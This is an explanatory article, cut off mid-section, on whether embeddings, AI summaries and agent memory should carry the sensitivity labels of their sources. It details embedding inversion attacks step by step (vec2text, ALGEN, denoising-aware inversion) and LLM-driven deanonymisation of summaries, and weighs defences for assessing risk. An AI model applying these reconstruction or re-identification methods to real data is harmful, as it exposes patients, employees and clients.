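# How embeddings, summaries and agent memory inherit the sensitivity of their sources

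## What does it mean for an output to inherit the sensitivity of its inputs?

A derived output is anything a computer system computes from source data, such as an AI assistant's five-line summary of a contract, the list of numbers a search tool computes from a patient's file, or the note an assistant stores after a conversation. These sources may be confidential because a law, a promise to a client or a company rule limits who may read them. A derived output inherits the sensitivity of its sources to the extent that the same limits ought to apply to it. AI systems now produce many derived outputs and sometimes keep them after deleting the originals, so somebody has to decide how far the limits on the sources should apply to the outputs.

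### Embeddings, retrieval, summaries and memory

An *embedding* is a fixed-length list of numbers that represents the meaning of a text. A neural network computes these lists so that texts with similar meanings have lists that are close together. *How Harvey Secures Embeddings at Scale* (Hussain, 2026) illustrates this with a map of legal cases that places securities fraud beside tax evasion and far from breach of contract. (Harvey sells AI tools to law firms.) OpenAI's widely used text-embedding-3-small model normally produces 1,536 numbers, whether the text is a sentence or a page.

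A *vector database* stores embeddings and finds the ones nearest to a given embedding. *Retrieval* means fetching stored text for a language model, the kind of program that writes an assistant's answers. The system embeds the user's question, finds the passages with the nearest embeddings and adds them to the model's input, so the answer can draw on documents that weren't in the model's training data.

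A *summary* is a shorter text that a model writes from a longer one. Unlike an embedding, it can be read directly by a person, and the model rather than the original author determines what it includes.

An *agent* is a language model that works through a task in steps, using tools such as search or email. *Agent memory* is the records that an agent keeps from past sessions and reads in later ones. The survey *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026) describes it as a loop of writing, managing and reading. Lahjouji and Colaco (2026) point out in *Agents That Know Too Much* that data an agent wrote down for one user can resurface for another.

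Systems also use these objects in sequence. An agent may use an embedding to find a passage in a document, summarise the passage, save the summary to memory and answer a question from that memory a month later. By then, little in the answer shows that it came from the document.

### Why firms treat them as less sensitive

An embedding can reveal the text it was made from, even though it looks like a row of random numbers. In The Gradient's *Do text embeddings perfectly encode text?*, Jack Morris, who studies how to turn embeddings back into text, describes an engineer whose database stores only these random-seeming numbers and never any text. The engineer could easily conclude, wrongly, that the database doesn't contain the customer's documents. A firm may even keep only the embeddings on purpose, to comply with a policy of storing no more data than it needs.

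Cursor, a coding assistant, promises in its *Privacy and Data Governance* documentation that it discards a customer's code after embedding it and keeps only "one-way" vectors that nobody can turn back into source code. CloudBees, whose software picks which tests to run after a change to a program, says in *Data privacy and protection* that it deletes the source code within minutes and keeps the vectors for as long as the customer's account is active. It compares a vector to a fingerprint, which does not contain the person who left it.

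The fingerprint comparison is too reassuring. CloudBees uses text-embedding-3-small, and Elaasar and Lopes (2026), in *How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?*, tried to reconstruct short texts from that model's vectors. Ignoring capitalization and stray spaces, they recovered 47.4% of health-related prompts and 9.8% of code snippets exactly. Their texts were only 60 to 80 characters long, so the result does not show that anyone could rebuild a whole source file, but it does show that embeddings are not inherently private. A Cursor security page quoted by Willison (2025) was closer to the evidence than the company's flat promise. It called an attack "somewhat difficult" but conceded that an intruder in the vector database could definitely learn things about the code.

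Harvey, by contrast, treats embeddings as an extension of the source data, with the same encryption and retention periods. Hussain has a good argument for this. Cryptographers design hash functions, which turn data into short codes, to be irreversible, and even those need decades of scrutiny. Embeddings have the opposite purpose of preserving as much of the meaning as possible.

### Recovery, inference and combination

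Protected information can reach a derived output in three ways.

In *recovery*, a reader can extract the sensitive information from the output. For example, they can read a patient's name in a summary that repeats it, or use technical methods to reconstruct a text from its embedding.

*Inference* means working out a sensitive fact from an output that doesn't state it. For example, attackers can question a retrieval system and judge from its ordinary answers whether a particular document is in its store. If the store holds a cancer clinic's patient files, learning that someone's file is there strongly suggests that they have cancer.

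In *combination*, several outputs together reveal a sensitive fact that none of them reveals alone. *The Sum Leaks More Than Its Parts* (2025) tests this with scenarios that split a sensitive attribute across several agents, so that an adversary who questioned them all might piece together what no single agent could reveal.

Lahjouji and Colaco call it inference when one response lets a reader deduce a hidden attribute, and combination when the deduction takes two or more responses together. They class the reconstruction of text from embeddings as inference, but it is better treated separately because it needs a different check. Anyone who holds an embedding can test whether its text is recoverable by running a reconstruction attack on it. Inference, by contrast, depends on what readers know and how well they reason, and combination depends on other outputs that the person labelling this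 one may never see.

### What the data-processing inequality settles

Information theory sets a ceiling on all of this. Let X be a fact that someone wants to protect, Y a document that bears on it and Z an output computed from the document. The entropy H(X) measures, in bits, how uncertain an observer is about X, and H(X|Y) is the uncertainty left once the observer has read Y. The difference is the mutual information between the two, the amount that Y tells about X:

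I(X;Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y)

The *data-processing inequality* holds whenever Y comes from X and Z comes from Y alone:

I(X;Z) ≤ I(X;Y)

In words, no processing of a document can add information about the fact behind it. The processing may include random choices, provided that they do not themselves depend on X. The proof in *Divergence, Entropy, Information* (2017) takes a few lines. Split what Y and Z together tell about X in two ways:

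I(X;Y) + I(X;Z|Y) = I(X;Z) + I(X;Y|Z)

The term I(X;Z|Y) is what Z adds about X for someone who already has Y, and it is zero because Z comes from Y alone. I(X;Y|Z) cannot be negative, so I(X;Y) is at least as large as I(X;Z).

If the output Z comes from the document Y alone, anyone entitled to read Y learns nothing further about X from Z, so a label that protects Z as strictly as Y is always enough. An AI assistant's output often has other sources, because the model brings knowledge from its training and may have read other documents in the same session. Z can then reveal at most what all of those inputs jointly reveal about X, which can be more than any one of them reveals.

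The inequality also does not determine which facts survive. A summary's length and detail are therefore poor guides to its sensitivity. For example, if X is the suit of a card drawn at random from a full deck, the uncertainty about X is two bits, and seeing the card removes both. A "summary" that reports only the card's colour has two possible values and gives one bit about the suit, while one that reports only its face value has thirteen and gives none. The more detailed summary is the harmless one here, but if the secret were the face value, the colour would be the harmless summary.

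The inequality also allows equality, so an output may keep all the information in its input. An embedding can have more than enough room for its source text, although embedding models do discard information, as CloudBees stresses. In an example from The Gradient, about 25 words are embedded as 768 numbers of 32 bits each, or 24,576 bits, while the plain text would take perhaps 1,200 bits. Morris reports never having seen two different texts share an embedding in these experiments.

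A harder problem arises when the reader already knows something else. Dwork and Naor (2010) give an example in *On the Difficulties of Disclosure Prevention in Statistical Databases*. Suppose a person's exact height were secret, and a database released the average height of women by nationality. An adversary has heard that Terry Gross, an American radio host, is two inches shorter than the average Lithuanian woman. The average is a harmless statistic and the clue alone reveals little, but an adversary who has both can calculate Gross's exact height.

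If W is what the reader already knows, I(X;Z|W) may be larger or smaller than I(X;Z). In the extreme case, a secret bit scrambled with a random key reveals nothing about the secret to a reader without the key and all of it to a reader who has the key. Dwork and Naor use this trick to prove that, for practically any database that gives useful answers, some piece of outside information is useless alone but yields a secret when combined with those answers. This means that no useful release can be safe against every possible reader. The theorem does not show that such outside information is common, and Dwork and Naor concede that their adversary is "arguably contrived". They propose differential privacy as an alternative, which limits how much any one person's data can affect a release.

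The inequality still holds for a reader who knows W, so that reader learns no more from the output than they would from the document. This helps little if the output goes to people who were never allowed to see the document, because whoever labels the output seldom knows what W is.

*From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) objects that classical information theory ignores the effort needed to extract information, because it assumes an observer with unlimited computing power. Mathematicians derive new knowledge from axioms without new data, and the game-playing program AlphaZero reached superhuman strength from little more than the rules. The paper argues that computation can create usable information for an observer with limited computing power. Something similar probably applies to summaries. An employee with access to ten thousand pages of correspondence may never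 find the four messages that together reveal a planned layoff. A summary that puts those messages side by side adds no information by the classical measure, but it lets the employee learn about the layoff.

### Sensitivity labels and the highest-label rule

Organisations use *sensitivity labels* to mark who may see data or how people must handle it. NIST, the US standards institute, defines a security label in its glossary entry *label* as information that "represents the security level of an object". Microsoft's commercial labels work in much the same way, and its *Learn about sensitivity labels* compares a label to a stamp that stays with a file wherever it goes. Each organisation chooses and ranks its own levels, such as Public, General and Confidential. By default, users must give a reason to replace a label with a lower one.

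A derived output has no sensitivity label when it is first created. The usual way to assign one is the *highest-label rule*, under which the output takes the most restrictive label among its inputs. Microsoft's *Define Sensitivity Label Inheritance Requirements for AI Outputs* describes this as the built-in behaviour of Copilot, the company's AI assistant for office work.

Suppose an office manager asks an assistant for one paragraph about Thursday's dinner, to send to the restaurant. The assistant reads three documents: the restaurant's menu, labelled Public; a travel list of the six colleagues flying in, labelled Internal; and a memo about a planned merger, labelled Restricted, which explains why they are meeting. Under the highest-label rule, the paragraph is Restricted, whatever it contains.

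The data-processing inequality justifies the rule's caution, because the paragraph can't contain more information about the company than the three documents it was made from. Anyone cleared for Restricted material may read all three, so the Restricted label ensures, as no lower label would, that the paragraph tells its readers nothing about the company that they weren't already allowed to know.

Suppose the paragraph asks for a table for six and the set menu. Its Restricted label is too high, because nothing in it comes from the memo, and the manager cannot send it to a restaurant that has no clearance for Restricted material. Suppose instead that it asks for a private room where two boards can toast their agreement, and the assistant saves it as Internal. That label is too low, because every employee can now read about the merger.

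A reader can't always tell the two cases apart from the words alone. If the paragraph asks for a table for eight, it looks as harmless as before. But the travel list has six names, and the other two guests appear only in the memo. The number means nothing to the restaurant, but a colleague with the travel list can work out that two outsiders are coming to dinner and start to wonder who they are.

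Both errors have counterparts in real products. Microsoft warns that if a summary of highly confidential files has no label, or a lower one than the files, it may end up in places where filters would have blocked the originals. This can happen in Copilot. Microsoft notes that a label on a team's workspace does not pass to the messages inside, so a summary of chat from a Confidential team shows no label. As for the other error, Copilot adds no text at all if it cannot apply the inherited label to the document it is writing into, for instance because the user has no access to that label.

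One reason to err towards a higher label is that someone with authority can review the output and lower its label later, whereas nobody can take back a leaked merger. But labels that are too high cause more trouble as outputs are reused. If the assistant saves its Restricted request for a table for six to memory, the next answer that draws on that memory is also Restricted, and so is anything derived from that answer. This is the start of label creep, in which more and more data ends up under the strictest label until labels stop being useful.

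## How much of a text can be recovered from its embedding, and can that be prevented?

The highest-label rule looks most excessive for embeddings, because nobody can read a merger memo by looking at 1,536 numbers. Whether those numbers should carry the memo's label depends on how well an attacker can perform *inversion*, which means reconstructing a text, or facts in it, from its embedding.

### How much room a vector has

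A vector from text-embedding-3-small takes up 49,152 bits at the usual 32 bits per number. Language models handle text in *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, and choosing one token from a vocabulary of 50,000 takes log₂(50,000) ≈ 15.6 bits. A text of 32 tokens, about two short sentences, therefore takes about 500 bits, or about 1% of the vector's size. The whole vector has room for about 3,100 tokens, which is several pages.

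A vector can have room for 49,152 bits without holding the full text, because a model could in principle use all of them to record the topic very precisely. The practical way to find out what a vector holds is to attack it. If an attack recovers the text, the vector held enough information to identify it. A failed attack does not show that the information is missing, because a better attack might recover it.

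### Guess, compare, correct

Morris, Kuleshov and colleagues (2023), in *Text Embeddings Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text*, introduced vec2text, the method that most later work builds on or competes with. It assumes an attacker who has stolen a vector e and can also run texts through the embedding model that produced it, written φ. For a commercial model, that takes no more than a customer account. The attacker looks for the text whose own embedding lies closest to e:

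x̂ = argmaxₓ cos(φ(x), e)

Here cos is *cosine similarity*, which equals 1 when two vectors point in the same direction and falls as the angle between them grows. Trying every text is hopeless, because there are more than 10¹⁵⁰ possible texts of 32 tokens. Vec2text searches in rounds instead:

1. A language model, trained beforehand on millions of texts paired with their vectors, takes the stolen vector and writes a first guess.
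2. The attacker runs the guess through the embedding model to get its vector.
3. The attacker subtracts the guess's vector from the stolen one. The difference shows in which direction the guess is off.
4. A second trained model takes both vectors, their difference and the words of the guess, and writes a corrected text.
5. The attacker repeats steps 2 to 4, up to 50 times. The strongest version keeps several candidate texts in each round and drops those whose vectors are furthest from the target.

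In one example, the hidden text described Nabo Gass, a German painter and glass artist born in Ebingen on 25 August 1954. The first guess had the right name, but it gave Gass's birthplace as Erlangen and the year as 1974, and it didn't mention painting or glass. After one correction, the year and both occupations were right. After the second, only a comma was missing, and after the third, the guess matched the original exactly.

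Most of the exact recoveries depend on feedback from the embedding model. After 50 rounds, a version that re-embedded its guesses to get this feedback recovered 52.0% of texts exactly, while a version that edited its guesses without re-embedding them recovered 4.2%.

### What vec2text recovered

Morris's team first attacked GTR-base, an openly available embedding model that represents each text as 768 numbers. Vec2text recovered 92% of 32-token Wikipedia passages exactly with its full search, but none with its first guess alone. It recovered 60.9% of 32-token web passages from OpenAI's text-embedding-ada-002, an older commercial model.

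Longer texts were much harder to recover exactly. On web passages averaging 81 tokens, exact recovery from the OpenAI model fell to 8.0%, though the reconstructions still scored 84 out of 100 for *word overlap*, a measure of how many words two texts share in any order. Accuracy also fell on kinds of text absent from the training data, but these collections differed in length too, so the effects of length and unfamiliarity are hard to separate. The attack recovered 66% of short Quora questions exactly, but on news articles cut to 128 tokens, word overlap was only 51.5.

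In the most troubling result, Vec2text recovered 89% of the patients' and doctors' full names from embeddings of hospital notes, though it recovered only 26% of the notes exactly. The researchers cut each note to 32 tokens and used a version with invented names, because the public version contains no real ones. An attack can therefore reveal whom a note is about even when it doesn't recover the note exactly.

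In *Rethinking the Privacy of Text Embeddings*, Seputis, Li and colleagues (2025) repeated the experiments with the inverters that Morris's team had released. They exactly recovered 94% of 32-token Wikipedia passages, slightly above the original figure. This confirms the measurement but doesn't show that a second team could train an equally good inverter from scratch.

The reproduction also found that inverters did best on texts close to their training length. Morris's team had not released the inverter it trained for 32-token texts embedded with the OpenAI model, so Seputis and colleagues used the one trained for 128-token texts. It recovered 4.8% of the 32-token texts, compared with 60.9% in the original study. Results on several unfamiliar collections were also well below the published ones, perhaps because the original team had used other versions of the inverter and smaller samples.

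Seputis and colleagues then tried passwords, which have little meaning for an embedding to capture. They drew 1,000 from each of three strength classes in a leaked collection. The inverter for the OpenAI model, which had not been trained on passwords, recovered 36% of the easy ones, 22% of the medium ones and 4% of the hard ones. The GTR-base inverter recovered none. Even a low recovery rate is a risk, because a thief needs only one working password and a search index over a company's chat messages probably contains a few.

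### Commercial models in 2026

Elaasar and Lopes, whose results for health prompts and code are in the last section, trained vec2text to recover text from the embeddings of two current commercial models and GTR-base. They tested it on 800 texts in each of five categories, all 60 to 80 characters long so that differences in length would not distort the comparison. The table gives the percentage they recovered exactly.

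| Type of text | GTR-base | mistral-embed | text-embedding-3-small |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health-related instructions | 14.8 | 31.6 | 47.4 |
| General instructions | 11.1 | 18.5 | 24.5 |
| Paraphrased instructions | 8.1 | 12.6 | 19.8 |
| Wikipedia passages | 9.0 | 9.9 | 14.4 |
| Short code snippets | 6.0 | 7.0 | 9.8 |

The health-related texts behind the 47.4% figure were prompts that contained words such as "symptom" or "doctor", not patient records, and Elaasar and Lopes warn against applying the figure to clinical systems. Many such prompts begin with the same stock phrases, which makes them easier to guess. The study had no control condition in which the inverter worked without the right vector, so it cannot show how much of the success came from the embedding and how much from the inverter's ability to predict likely sentences. Stock phrases alone could hardly produce hundreds of exact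 matches, but they may well explain why health prompts were recovered more successfully than general ones. The study also did not measure how often names or numbers were recovered, and it trained each inverter only once.

The recovery rates in the table are best read as minimums, because they depend on the attack as well as the embedding. Morris's team recovered 92% of Wikipedia passages from GTR-base vectors, while Elaasar and Lopes later recovered 9.0% from the same model. But they trained on web passages rather than Wikipedia, stopped after five corrections rather than 50, and kept one candidate per round. The table therefore doesn't show that GTR-base is the safest of the three models.

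### What the attacker needs

Vec2text takes a lot of computation to prepare. Elaasar and Lopes estimate that their three sets of inverters took 773 hours of processor time on high-end graphics cards, and each set works for only one embedding model. The attacker also has to query that model during every attack. Researchers have since found ways around each of these requirements, though most of them are somewhat less accurate.

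*Transferable Embedding Inversion Attack* (2024) describes an attacker who cannot query the victim's embedding model but has a leaked set of texts with their vectors. The attacker trains a substitute model on the leak and learns to invert the substitute. The results were modest. Raelijohn, Gambs and Rajotte (2026), in *Embedding Inference Attack*, cite a test on OpenAI embeddings in which the attack scored 22 out of 100 on ROUGE-L, a measure of how many words two texts share in the same order, compared with 14 for an older attack.

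Xiao (2026), in *Embedding Inversion via Conditional Masked Diffusion Language Models*, also avoids querying the embedding model during the attack. Vec2text writes each guess one token at a time and then has to re-embed it. Xiao's model starts with every position blank and fills in all the tokens together over eight passes, guided by the stolen vector. The attacker still has to train the model beforehand. Xiao tested it on 32-token texts.

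*Training data.* Chen, Xu and Bjerva (2025), in *ALGEN*, cut the number of leaked pairs from millions to at most 1,000. Their attacker first trains a text generator on public sentences and a freely available embedding model, which took three hours on one graphics card. This generator can read only the attacker's own kind of vector, so the attacker needs a translation from the victim's kind. For each leaked text, the attacker has the victim's vector and can compute their own. If the rows of E_V are the victim's vectors and the rows of E_A are the attacker's, ordinary least squares gives the matrix W that best turns one into the other:

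W = (E_Vᵀ E_V)⁻¹ E_Vᵀ E_A

Multiplying any other stolen vector by W converts it into a form the generator can decode. With 1,000 pairs, the method scored about 41 on ROUGE-L against two OpenAI models. With the same amount of data, vec2text scored below 20 on the models Chen and colleagues used to compare the two methods. The paper also claims partial success with a single leaked pair, but that score was about 10, and random vectors scored 7.

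ALGEN's output is usually a rough paraphrase. Its generator scored 19 against text-embedding-ada-002 when it was trained on a different collection of English text from the victim's, compared with 24 when it was trained on the same collection. An English generator applied to French vectors often produced English. For example, it turned a French definition of an organic compound into "a chemical compound composed of carbon", which an attacker who reads no French could still use.

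In *Universal Zero-shot Embedding Inversion*, Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov (2025) replaced the trained inverter with an off-the-shelf language model. Their method, ZSinvert, has the model propose wordings, keeps those whose embeddings are closest to the stolen vector, and then has the model paraphrase and correct them. It needs the stolen vector and query access to the embedding model, but no leaked texts, and the same procedure works for any text embedding. Zhang and colleagues claim only that it recovers key information about the text's meaning, not that it restores the wording.

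Kim, Kang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Zero2Text* that searches of this kind need too many queries to be practical, and that alignment methods such as ALGEN rely on leaked texts similar to the victim's. Zero2Text also uses an off-the-shelf language model to write candidates. It embeds some of them with the victim's model, uses the results to learn a translation like ALGEN's W during the attack, and judges further candidates with that translation. The attacker needs only the stolen vector and permission to query the victim's model, without any leaked texts or prior training.

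Raelijohn and colleagues compared six attacks, from vec2text to Zero2Text, and found that each needs either access to the embedding model or leaked pairs of texts and vectors. Their experiments suggest that a firm can't rely on keeping its choice of embedding model secret, because an attacker may be able to identify it. The researchers assumed a search system over public documents and an attacker who can see only which documents it returns. The attacker runs the same searches with each model on a list of candidates and rules out every model that returns different documents.

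Strings of random letters worked particularly well as queries. With 13 open models and three documents returned per search, all eleven random strings tested distinguished the models. Refusing to return documents below a similarity score of 0.5 stopped the random strings from working, but 580 of 7,433 ordinary questions still identified the model. The method requires the true model to be on the attacker's list, which is a reasonable assumption because commercial providers publish the names of the models they offer.

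### Adding noise, and taking it away again

The simplest defence is to add a small random number to each entry of a vector before storing it. Search can still work because the right document only has to stay closer to the question than the wrong ones do. Recovering the exact wording depends on finer differences, which the noise obscures.

Morris's team found an amount of noise that seemed ideal, drawn from a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.01. It lowered search quality across a range of tasks by about 2%, while vec2text's reconstruction quality fell to 13% of its former level. They measured reconstruction with BLEU, a score from 0 to 100 for how many short runs of words two texts share. There was little room to add more noise. On a standard collection of web searches, the quality score for the top ten results (where 1 is perfect) fell from 0.647 without noise to 0.633 at 0.01 and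 to zero at 0.1.

The same noise was much less effective against ALGEN, lowering its ROUGE-L on text-embedding-ada-002 embeddings from 38 to 36. It did more damage to the legitimate use that Chen and colleagues tested, reducing accuracy on a three-way classification task from 74.5% to 67%. Five times as much noise cut ROUGE-L to 21, but accuracy fell to 49.5%, not far above the 40.5% that a classifier reached on random vectors.

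Morris's team had warned that its inverters had trained only on clean vectors, so an attacker who prepared for the noise might do better. Wang, Cui and colleagues (2026) built such an attack in *Denoising-Aware Inversion*. The attacker never sees a clean vector, even for their own texts, because the victim's system adds fresh noise to every vector it returns. They need to know how strong the noise is, but for a model whose embeddings have 768 numbers, they can estimate this to within about 1% by embedding one sentence ten times and measuring how much the results vary.

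Training vec2text directly on noisy vectors helps only a little, because of what Wang and colleagues call the "Double Noise Trap". Vec2text corrects a guess using the difference between the stolen vector and the guess's vector. If both are noisy, the difference contains the noise from both. At a noise level of 0.01, the noise shifts a vector of 768 numbers by a distance of about 0.28, and the difference between two such vectors is off by about 0.39. As the guess improves, the real difference shrinks but the noise does not, so the corrections end up mostly reflecting noise.

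The remedy is to clean both vectors before comparing them. Suppose z is the clean vector, y is the noisy one, and h is a neural network that tries to turn y back into z. The obvious way to train h is to minimize its error, ‖h(y) − z‖², but the attacker does not have z. A result from statistics, Stein's unbiased risk estimate, supplies a formula that has the same average value and does not contain z:

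‖h(y) − y‖² + 2σ² div h(y) − dσ²

Here σ is the noise level, d is the number of entries in the vector, and div h(y) measures how strongly the network's output responds to small changes in its input. The first term penalizes output that differs from the vector the network received, and the second penalizes output that follows that vector too closely, noise included. A network that returned its input unchanged would score 0 on the first term and 2dσ² on the second. The total would be dσ², the average squared size of the noise left in the vector. To score lower, the network has to learn where the vectors of real texts tend to lie and move noisy ones back towards that region.

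Wang and colleagues trained such a network, then trained an inverter on its output and tuned the two together. Finally, they trained a corrector that compares only cleaned vectors. They tested the result on texts of up to 32 tokens from two embedding models, with a noise level of 0.01. The table gives the BLEU scores.

| Attack | GTR-base | GTE-base |
|---|---|---|
| Vec2text trained on clean vectors, attacking noisy ones | 13.5 | 8.5 |
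| Vec2text trained on noisy vectors, attacking noisy ones | 19.2 | 12.5 |
| Denoising-aware inversion, attacking noisy vectors | 48.8 | 31.5 |
| Vec2text with no noise anywhere | 62.5 | 43.9 |

Against a prepared attacker, the noise removed only about a quarter of the reconstruction score. The attack also kept most of its score on unfamiliar text. It scored 49 on medical exam questions, against 67 without noise. On news items, which were longer, it scored 8, but vec2text scored only 10 on clean vectors. Without retraining, the attack still scored 40 on familiar text when the noise was doubled to 0.02.

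ZSinvert did badly in the same tests. Its reconstructions had embeddings close to the target, with a cosine similarity of 0.86 for GTR-base and 0.96 for GTE-base. But their word overlap with the original text was 15 or less. Noise may therefore still stop an attacker who cannot train a model on the victim's noisy vectors.

### Rounding, learned noise and encryption

*Quantisation* means storing each number with fewer bits, which many databases already do to save space. Seputis and colleagues rounded GTR-base vectors from 32 bits per number to 8 and tested five document collections. Search quality barely changed, with the largest drop being from 0.261 to 0.256. Vec2text's BLEU score fell from 59 to 19 on one collection of arguments, but only from 36 to 27 on Quora questions.

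The attack was again trained on unrounded vectors, so rounding may not be as much better a trade-off than noise as it appears. After rounding, a GTR-base vector still has 768 × 8 = 6,144 bits, about twelve times what a 32-token text needs. An inverter trained on rounded vectors might regain most of the lost accuracy, as one trained on noisy vectors did. Until someone tests this, the low scores are weak evidence that rounding would stop an attacker who prepares for it. Rounding would set a hard limit on recovering the exact text only if it left fewer bits than the text requires, which for 32 tokens means less than one bit per number, and even then the vector could easily hold the gist.

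*TextCrafter* (Tang, Jiang and Niu, 2025) adds noise to embeddings, using a neural network trained to choose the noise's direction. Training rewards the network for keeping the vector close to the original and for preventing a classifier from detecting personal information. With this defence, vec2text's reconstructions had a BLEU score below 3. Accuracy across four classification tasks was between 74.5% and 79%, compared with 86% to 98.5% for unprotected vectors and 63% to 73% for plain noise with similar protection. Tang and colleagues did not measure search performance, and a loss of 11 to 23 points is large for a defence tested only against an attacker who had not prepared for it.

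Chen and colleagues tested noise designed to satisfy a local form of differential privacy, which mathematically limits how much a single released vector can reveal. Their results suggest that the noise worked against ALGEN. The attack's ROUGE-L scores were between 10.9 and 13.4 on protected vectors and 12.4 on random vectors, so it seems to have recovered nothing beyond what a generator produces from any input. Chen and colleagues conclude instead that the noise fails, because ALGEN kept more than a quarter of its ROUGE-L score. They also report that classification accuracy hardly suffered at the weakest privacy setting.

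That is the most encouraging defence result in this literature, but if a classifier can still sort the protected vectors, they still reveal the category of each text. This does little harm when the categories are positive and negative reviews, but it exposes sensitive information when they are diagnoses. Search has the same problem, because it works only if a vector reveals what its text is about. Morris's team makes a similar point about its own noise experiments, noting that an attacker who could reconstruct a note only poorly might still be able to tell which area of medicine it came from.

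Another defense is to scramble the vectors, for example by storing every vector's numbers in the same secret order. Legitimate users lose little, since similarities between vectors stay the same. But most of the leak remains, with ALGEN's score against text-embedding-ada-002 falling only from 38 to 34. Reordering is a linear operation, and so is ALGEN's translation matrix, so an attacker with enough leaked pairs learns a matrix that also undoes the scrambling.

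Proper encryption is far stronger, because a thief without the key gets nothing useful. It protects data on stolen disks and backups well. But an ordinary vector database has to decrypt vectors to compare them, so an intruder in the running system, or a dishonest operator, can still get at them. *Homomorphic encryption* would prevent this by allowing arithmetic on numbers that stay encrypted, and Morris and colleagues mention a 2022 proposal to compare text embeddings this way. Such arithmetic is slow, which matters when every search compares a question with a large collection. For most firms, the realistic protection is therefore ordinary encryption and strict control over who and what can read the vectors. These are the kind of precautions a firm takes with the documents, and they don't make the embedding itself less sensitive.

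### Which label an embedding should carry

On this evidence, an embedding should have the same sensitivity label as its source text. Morris and colleagues recommend treating embeddings like raw text, and Elaasar and Lopes ask for access controls and retention periods that suit the source. The case is simple for short texts because attackers have recovered many of them word for word, including from the embeddings of a commercial model that firms use today.

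It is less certain that longer texts can be recovered. AnythingLLM, an open-source assistant that Raelijohn and colleagues tested, by default splits documents into pieces of about 1,000 tokens and embeds each piece. Nobody has shown how to restore a passage that long from its vector, and the vec2text experiments stopped at 128 tokens, where the reconstructions were already poor. A firm could cite this to justify a lower sensitivity label for the vector of a long passage. But a text-embedding-3-small vector has 49,152 bits and a 1,000-token passage needs only about 15,600, so limited capacity does not protect the passage. An attacker also doesn't need all of it, since one name and one diagnosis are enough to do harm.

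Attacks also improve over time, which is another reason not to give embeddings a lower sensitivity label. The noise level that looked close to ideal in 2023 had largely failed against a prepared attacker by 2026. A vector that leaks today can be attacked with later methods, and its owner cannot add a better defence to the leaked copy. Noise and quantisation are useful as extra obstacles, especially quantisation, which barely reduces search quality. But to justify a lower label, a defence would need to limit what can be recovered by any attack, and a low recovery score for one attack does not establish that limit.

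The usual objection to high sensitivity labels is that they stop people from using harmless material. This is less of a problem for embeddings than for summaries, because hardly anyone needs to read or forward an embedding. But if a firm gives the whole database one label, a single Restricted merger memo among ten thousand restaurant menus would make the entire index Restricted, and most employees could no longer search the menus. A firm can avoid this by labeling each vector separately and limiting each search to vectors whose texts the user may read.

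Giving vectors the label of their source has some inconvenient consequences. A firm that may not send its documents to an outside company may not send it the embeddings either. When a retention rule requires the firm to delete a document, it must delete the vectors too. Users' questions also need labels, because a search system embeds whatever the user types. An employee who asks the company's assistant about sick leave after a miscarriage has written a short, conventionally phrased sentence about health, which is close to the kind of text that Elaasar and Lopes recovered most often. If the system logs the vectors of its users' questions, that log may need a stricter label than many of the documents they searched.

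## What do summaries give away about the texts behind them?

Anyone who has a summary can read it without an inversion attack. Its sensitivity depends on what the model left in and how many texts it summarised. Every fact in a summary of one hospital record is about one patient, and Copilot's summary of one confidential email likewise describes only that email. A summary of ten thousand conversations can describe what they have in common without describing any single one. Organisations use both kinds of summary to share material more widely than they could share the originals, usually after telling the model to leave out names.

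### What is left when the names are gone

Suppose a model summarises a patient's record and omits her name, address and date of birth. It keeps the facts that she is 47, lives in a town of 20,000 people and has a disease that affects one person in 10,000. About two people in the town would have that disease, and they are unlikely both to be women of 47, so her neighbours would know who she is. Privacy researchers call such details *quasi-identifiers*, because none of them identifies a person alone but a few together often do.

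In *How Private are Language Models in Abstractive Summarization?*, Hughes, Ma and Aletras (2024) tested how well models leave personal details out of summaries. They added invented personal details to anonymised hospital records and refugee cases, then asked six models to summarise the texts without those details. Two doctors summarised 74 of the hospital records under the same rule. The doctors leaked no names, dates or places, but their leak rate for gender was 4% because of pronouns such as "she". GPT-4o also leaked no names or dates, but its leak rate was 8% for gender and 12.4% for places. DeepSeek-Chat leaked 2% of names. Models newer than these, which date from 2024, may follow the instruction better.

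Hughes and colleagues counted only names, gender, race, dates and places, so even a perfect score would not guarantee that a summary was anonymous. One of DeepSeek-Chat's summaries described a retired engineer who lived with a spouse and whose mother had had urosepsis and whose father had had heart failure. The people checking the summaries disagreed about whether this was a leak, and one thought the parents' illnesses would make the family easier to identify.

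Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *PrivMeSA*, measured how far the details in a description narrow the search for a patient. In their study, a language model inside a hospital describes emergency patients to a stronger model outside and asks for advice. A simulated attacker collected facts such as age, sex, vital signs and main complaint from these messages and looked for matches among 205,504 real patients. In one set-up, ten or fewer patients matched in 74% of cases. The attack requires the patient register, which a hospital employee might have but a stranger would not. The researchers then trained the local model to answer the medical questions correctly while avoiding identifying combinations of facts. That share fell from 74% to zero and accuracy rose, so a description can be useful to a doctor without singling out the patient.

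An attacker without a register can search the web. *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers* (2026) used interviews that Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had published without names. In some of them, scientists described a recent research project. A model with web search can sometimes use a project's specialised vocabulary and unusual problem to find the resulting publication, which names the scientist. The attack identified the speakers in 6 of 24 interviews.

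Wen and Li (2026), in *AgentDoxx*, repeated this with 822 synthetic interviews, each based on the web pages of a real person. The five best attackers named the right person in 47% to 48% of cases. When they masked the names of people, organisations and other entities in a sample of the solved interviews, at least one attacker still solved 85.3% of them. Everyone in the study had a public web page, so most people would be harder to find. In 1,250 real interviews, Wen and Li could verify only 43 matches (3.4%).

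A summary contains fewer clues to someone's identity than the full transcript, but the detail that identifies them is often the one readers need most. For example, any decent summary of a scientist's interview would mention the project it was about, even if the project identifies the scientist.

*Conformal Privacy Auditing* (2026) proposes checking each text before release. Its main example is a healthcare provider that publishes case summaries without names. A simulated attacker uses clues in a summary to rank the possible patients. A statistical procedure then produces a shortlist that includes the right patient with a chosen probability, such as 95%. If the list is too short, the provider removes more detail or withholds the summary. As a model for the cut-off, the paper cites guidance from Ontario's privacy commissioner that sets the acceptable risk at 0.09, or about one in eleven. But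 the check depends on the simulated attacker, and a real attacker who knows more about the patients could produce a shorter list.

### How Clio summarises a crowd

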